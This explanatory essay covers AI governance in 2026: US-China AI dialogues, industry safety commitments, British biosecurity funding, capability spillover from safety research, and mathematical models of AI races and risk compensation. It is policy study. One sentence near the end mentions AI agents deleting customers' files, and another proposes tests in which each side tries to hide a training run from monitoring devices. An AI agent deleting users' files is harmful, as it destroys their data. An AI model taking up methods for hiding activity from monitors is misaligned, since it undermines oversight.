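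On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. These commitments are more definite than an endorsement because outsiders can see whether the evaluators arrive and what access they get. Working inside the companies would also give the evaluators practice that would be useful under a later agreement.

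In the White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable. Auditors could learn useful things about how the companies manage risk, but the accord does not limit the pace of development or create a fund for protective research.

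The American and Chinese governments had begun talking about AI by then. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes exchanges during trade consultations in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that later that month the two governments agreed to establish a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, with another exchange due by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly the same except that the American one uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one has "AI".

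The channel will be of little use until the United States and China agree on what to report. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 expected the November talks to cover how to classify risks, which incidents to report and how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report.

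On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. That same week, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

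UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the US and Chinese governments had set their next AI dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considered an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A shared method of testing models is a more realistic goal, since neither country would have to accept a limit.

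### Where governments committed money

The clearest financial commitments came from elsewhere. In October the British government announced a package that included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) lists the main sums in euros, although the dollar conversion matches pounds. Canada and Germany had already agreed to support LawZero's work on Scientist AI.

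| Work | Funder | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| AI Biosecurity Lab | Britain | £100 million |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | OpenAI and Anthropic | Up to £200 million in credits and model access |
| Countermeasures against pathogens | Britain | £65 million |
| AI Security Institute | Britain | £120 million in extra funding |
| Finding vulnerabilities and improving cyber defences | Britain | £130 million |
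| Scientist AI | Canada and Germany | Up to C$300 million |

*UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are contributing credits and model access to the laboratory, not cash. Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* puts each company's contribution at £100 million. Credits can help scientists analyse sequences or design vaccines, but they cannot pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment. They may also cost the companies less than their face value, because the companies pay only to run their models.

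Britain's package is a national programme, though other countries may benefit from the results. It resembles the case in which one country values protection enough to pay for it alone. The support for Scientist AI is closer to a pooled fund, with two governments sharing the cost of an uncertain idea. An earlier British programme, the Alignment Project, began in July 2025 with £15 million for alignment research. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.

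None of these programmes is the international effort that the July signatories requested. The AI Security Institute's extra money could improve the tests that an agreement would rely on, but testing a model does not show how many chips a rival has or what the chips are being used for. The United States and China could start on that problem with an experiment like the one in 1988. Engineers from both countries could install monitoring devices in a small test cluster, let each side try to hide a training run from the other, and publish how often each side succeeded. They would not need to reveal a commercial model or agree on a limit first.

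## How protective technology can weaken an agreement or speed a race

Protective technology can do harm even when its developers mean well. They may misjudge its effects, deliver it too late, or discover something that also makes dangerous systems more capable. If the protection works, AI developers may respond by taking bigger risks, and governments may see less need for an agreement.

### Misjudged effects

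When the writer Havelock Ellis asked Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, whether the gun would make war more terrible, Maxim answered that it would make war impossible. According to Sandberg, people have made the same false claim about many other weapons. Maxim had a financial interest in his gun, but the Soviet censors who cleared Ufimtsev's radar research missed a military use even though they were looking for one.

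Sandberg accepts that some effects of technology can be predicted. Physicists could tell long before anyone built a nuclear weapon that it would be far more destructive than a conventional one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical ones. People could also foresee that better language models would enable new scams, since they would improve on what earlier models could already do. Cars spread slowly enough for engineers to study accidents and add safety features. By these standards, the effects of an air filter are easy to foresee, but those of an AI system that can do almost any kind of research are not.

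It can be harder to predict how a rival will react to a technology than whether the technology will work. Ronald Reagan's proposed "Star Wars" shield was meant to protect Americans from long-range missiles. As Nielsen explains, many analysts thought the shield would also make the United States more likely to strike first, because the country would have less to fear from retaliation, and might provoke the Soviet Union into doing something rash. Even vaccines could help an attacker who immunised one population before releasing a disease on another, although Nielsen thinks they clearly reduce risk overall. In both cases, much of the danger comes from only one side having the protection. States can reduce that danger by sharing vaccines or limiting missile defences, as the superpowers did in 1972.

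### Capability spillover

Work on AI safety can also advance the abilities it is meant to make safe. The most disputed example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model to behave as people want. People choose the better of two answers from the model. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices, then trains the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

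In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, with about 900 human judgements. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the full-sized model, the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with a similar method, in November 2022. It had an estimated 100 million users within about two months, and competitors hurried to release their own chatbots.

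Nielsen and others argue that some alignment and safety work has plausibly brought superintelligence closer. Christiano defended the research on human feedback in a January 2023 essay, arguing that it had made little difference to AI companies' profits because simpler methods, such as training a model to imitate good answers, worked nearly as well. He also thought that without the research, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake.

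OpenAI's experiments give both sides some support. People preferred a version of GPT-3 trained only by imitation to the original, but they liked the version trained on human feedback more than either. Companies would probably have built useful chatbots without human feedback, though they might have come later or been worse. Nobody can measure how much of the investment that followed ChatGPT depended on the difference feedback made.

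Spillover can also come from research with no obvious commercial use. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that help it continue patterns from earlier in a text. Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues used a test based on this finding to design a new kind of language model that was faster on long texts.

Researchers have proposed ways to choose safety work that avoids this problem. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika suggested in 2022 asking whether a project improves safety relative to general capabilities, not only whether it improves safety. In 2024 Ren and colleagues applied a similar idea to safety tests. They gave each of many models a general capability score based on ordinary ability tests, then checked how closely the models' results on each safety test correlated with those scores. The correlation was strong for several popular safety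 tests, including one of truthfulness, so a developer could improve the results on these tests just by building a more capable model.

This comparison helps identify misleading tests, but it can't establish whether a particular project will speed up AI. A method might improve only a model's safety score and still attract customers who had found the model too unreliable. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt therefore also consider indirect effects, noting in Forethought's appendices that a new application can bring powerful AI closer by attracting investment, or delay it by drawing talented people away from other AI work.

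Another useful test is whether a developer with no interest in safety would want the result. Such a developer would want a better way to make models follow instructions, but would have little use for a device that lets foreign inspectors check a training run.

### When safety makes people take more risks

Developers may also use safer technology to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of how teams in a race trade safety for speed. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, *e*,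 measures how much teams mind losing.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *e* if the AI is safe, so the expected gain is *εse*/*μ*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*, so the expected loss is *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when

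*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. The table applies their formulas with *μ* set to 1.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 60% | 72% | 67% |
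| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues did not consider better safety technology, but it is easy to add to their model. If a new technique halves the speed a team gives up for each unit of safety, the effect is the same as doubling *μ*. Teams cut fewer corners because doing so gains them less speed. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero in the first column, from 67 to 33 per cent in the second, and from 67 to 42 per cent in the third.

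When safety research makes a powerful but dangerous design less dangerous, people who had avoided the design may start to use it, an effect called risk compensation. The research group Modeling Cooperation gives seat belts and bicycle helmets as examples where people take more risks but usually keep some of the safety benefit. Competition can remove the remaining safety benefit, because a company that accepts more danger may overtake its rivals.

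*Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a public interactive model of this problem. Each company chooses a combination of safety and performance. A safety breakthrough makes every level of performance safer, but companies may respond by choosing higher performance, so a small breakthrough may leave the total risk unchanged. Once more performance becomes too expensive, any further safety improvement reduces the risk. Small improvements therefore reduce risk most reliably when companies are reckless, because those companies are already choosing the highest performance they can.

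An invented example shows how better safety technology could make the total risk higher than before. Two states are racing, and one has to choose a design. A disaster would cost it 1 and losing would cost it 0.3. The cautious design has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster and, if there is no disaster, a 25 per cent chance of winning. Its expected cost is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.26.

The powerful design raises the chance of winning to 75 per cent. If its chance of causing a disaster is *d*, its expected loss is *d* + (1 − *d*) × 0.25 × 0.3, which is lower than 0.26 when *d* is below about 20 per cent.

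| Risk of the powerful design | Design the state chooses | Risk the state actually takes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Cautious | 5% |
| 18% | Powerful | 18% |
| 4% | Powerful | 4% |

Better safety technology raises the total risk when it makes the powerful design worth using but leaves it more dangerous than the design it replaces. If the harm to the state from losing were 0.6 instead of 0.3, the state would use the powerful design whenever the risk was below about 39 per cent. It would already be using that design at a risk of 25 per cent, so reducing the risk to 18 per cent would make everyone safer.

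*Safety Not Guaranteed*, still a preliminary draft in November 2022, reaches similar conclusions with a more detailed model, in which states gain knowledge over time and decide when to use a technology. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and a more cautious version of the technology carries a 5 per cent risk each time a state tries it. States in this example always use their most powerful version if its risk is below about 17 per cent, but above about 20 per cent they can settle into a pattern where neither uses the technology while one is ahead. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make an eventual disaster more likely. This is less likely to happen with bitter rivals, because they take large risks anyway.

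Modeling Cooperation considers such an increase in risk highly unlikely in practice. In the web app's model, it occurs only if the safety improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the winner. Competition would more plausibly cancel some or all of the safety benefit. No one has measured how much AI developers compensate for safety improvements.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development under three levels of risk. Falling behind led people to develop unsafely. However, the risk fell on the participant who took it, whereas an AI disaster would also harm other people. Rendall and colleagues worry that officials might accept a 10 per cent or greater chance of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

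An agreement can prevent compensation. If the states in the invented example had promised not to use the powerful design until its risk was below 5 per cent, reducing the risk from 25 to 18 per cent would have done no harm. Subsidising careful developers is less dependable, since *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that subsidies reliably improve safety only if the recipients are much more careful than their competitors. *The IAEA Solution* describes another bargain, in which the leading state shares some discoveries and the lagging state agrees not to pursue a particular technology. Both states would keep the bargain out of self-interest, but when technological leadership is very valuable, they would do so only for some sizes of lead.

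### What monitoring reveals about a race

Verification technology can affect a race by showing rivals how close they are. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the better team always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states. In their model, a state with a performance lead of *k* wins with probability

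1/(1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* measures how decisive a lead is. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is 52 per cent if *m* is 1 and 88 per cent if *m* is 20.

States compete less if they discover that they are far apart in capability, but they may drastically reduce safety if they discover that they are close. In the main example, public knowledge of both states' capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when *m* is above about 6. States in the model also have a reason to neglect safety when both could cause a disaster, because each depends partly on the other's precautions. With an enmity of 0.9 and no information about capabilities, states invest up to 45 per cent less in safety if each contributes equally to the overall risk than if only the winner's choices matter.

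Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects of information with cases from the Cold War. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed Americans that the two countries were closely matched in space technology, and President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a higher priority. Secrecy did more harm in the missile race, where American officials greatly overestimated the Soviet arsenal and built up their own. In 1961 they learned that they had 40 long-range missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The cases fit the theory, but they are weak evidence for it because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations.

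Secrecy also makes it harder to agree on a slower pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches this conclusion using a model of two firms that share the risk of a disaster. Verification can avoid much of the problem by revealing whether a state has complied without revealing how capable its AI is. Designers of verification systems therefore have a safety reason, as well as a commercial one, to protect secrets.

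### Weaker demand for an agreement

Protection can also make an agreement seem less necessary. In the invented signing model, a defence halved the expected harm from a rival's cheating, from 11 to 5.5. The party then signed, because the harm was now less than the benefit of mutual restraint, *B*, which was 8. But the same defence might make racing look safer, which would lower *B*. If *B* fell to 5, the expected harm would again be greater than the benefit, and the party would refuse to sign.

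With a stronger defence, the party might sign after all. Suppose *B* falls at the rate these figures imply, by 0.6 for every additional 10 per cent of the harm that the defence removes. A defence that removed 70 per cent of the harm would leave an expected harm of 3.3 and a benefit of 3.8, so the party would sign. However, the agreement would be worth less than half as much as it was without any defence, and the party might put little effort into negotiating or enforcing it.

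Refusing to sign does less damage if the defence has made racing safer. The greater danger is that a government will overestimate the defence, or count on one that doesn't exist yet. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms may race indefinitely when the risk of disaster is low, but not when it is high. A false sense of safety could therefore keep a dangerous race going.

The promise of alignment may already have this effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain that leading AI companies often answer concerns about catastrophe by saying that they will solve the alignment problem first and then build only aligned systems. This answer is reassuring only if the companies do solve the problem. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum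 cite, never provided the compute.

Researchers have studied a similar concern about removing carbon dioxide from the air. If people expect to remove it later, they may see less reason to cut emissions now. In 2017 Campbell-Arvai and colleagues had 984 American adults read about different kinds of removal. Reading about machines that capture carbon dioxide made climate change seem less threatening, which indirectly reduced support for cutting emissions. Reading about planting trees did not have this effect, and it increased support among conservatives.

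In a much larger experiment, Merk and Wagner (2024) showed advertisements to about 340,000 Facebook users and measured whether they engaged with an environmental group's work on cutting emissions. Information about carbon removal, or about reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, made little or no difference to engagement. This is a better test of what people do, but clicking on an advertisement is a much smaller commitment than accepting a carbon tax.

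Fear that a protective technology will weaken cooperation can itself do harm. In a 2022 experiment by Andrews, Delton and Kline, groups of players had to prevent a simulated climate disaster. One player in each group decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to reducing emissions. These players kept contributing when geoengineering was in use, but the decision-makers expected them to stop. Many decision-makers therefore avoided geoengineering, although using it would have left everyone better off.

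These experiments involved members of the public, but the most important decisions belong to governments and companies that can save money by waiting. In 2020 Duncan McLaren estimated how much warming could result if such organisations relied on removal that never happened, removal projects caused extra emissions, and the prospect of removal led organisations to cut emissions less. His upper estimate was an additional 1.4 °C. McLaren called it preliminary, and it depends on assumptions about how organisations would behave, so it indicates only how serious the problem could be.

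The concern about organisations is more relevant to AI, because a few governments and companies would negotiate any agreement. They could adopt a precaution from climate policy. The European Union's 2021 climate law lets at most 225 million tonnes of removals count towards its 2030 emissions target, so member states can't replace most of their cuts with promises of removal. An AI agreement could similarly keep its limits in place until inspectors had confirmed that a defence worked and was in use.

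### Protection that arrives too late

Protective work may take years, while AI abilities can change within months. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that competition shortens the time available for careful safety research. Some delays are hard to avoid. For example, AI chips redesigned for verification would take years to replace the old ones. If governments had already loosened their limits because they expected the new chips sooner, they would be worse off than if nobody had promised the chips.

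Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt reply that a small speed-up can still be valuable if it reverses the order in which two capabilities arrive. Suppose AI will be able to design a dangerous new pathogen in 24 months, and software that can recognise orders for its DNA will be ready in 26. Finishing the software three months sooner would put it one month ahead of the danger. The same speed-up would help much less if the software were two years behind. When AI progresses quickly, more developments are likely to fall within a few months of each other, so there may be more chances to change their order. But DNA suppliers would still have to install the software, and other kinds of protection take much longer to put in place.

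Companies can still cancel the gain from a publicly funded project by dropping similar work of their own in response. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think this might take a year or two, so the project could still help if the danger arrived before then. The lead could last longer if early progress made later progress easier, or if a successful project persuaded companies to invest more.

On Nielsen's account, markets are much worse at supplying safety where harm is delayed, hard to measure or falls on other people, so public money makes more difference there. By contrast, after several crashes of the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft, because passengers could see the danger and bore it themselves. An AI company likewise has good commercial reasons to stop its agents from deleting customers' files, so a grant for that work might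 change little.

Protective tools can also become obsolete before anyone needs them, just as deep learning made older translation software obsolete. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest concentrating on improvements that will be useful soon, or on resources that can outlast a particular model, such as high-quality datasets. For example, a collection of realistic attempts to hide a training run could help engineers test many generations of monitoring devices.
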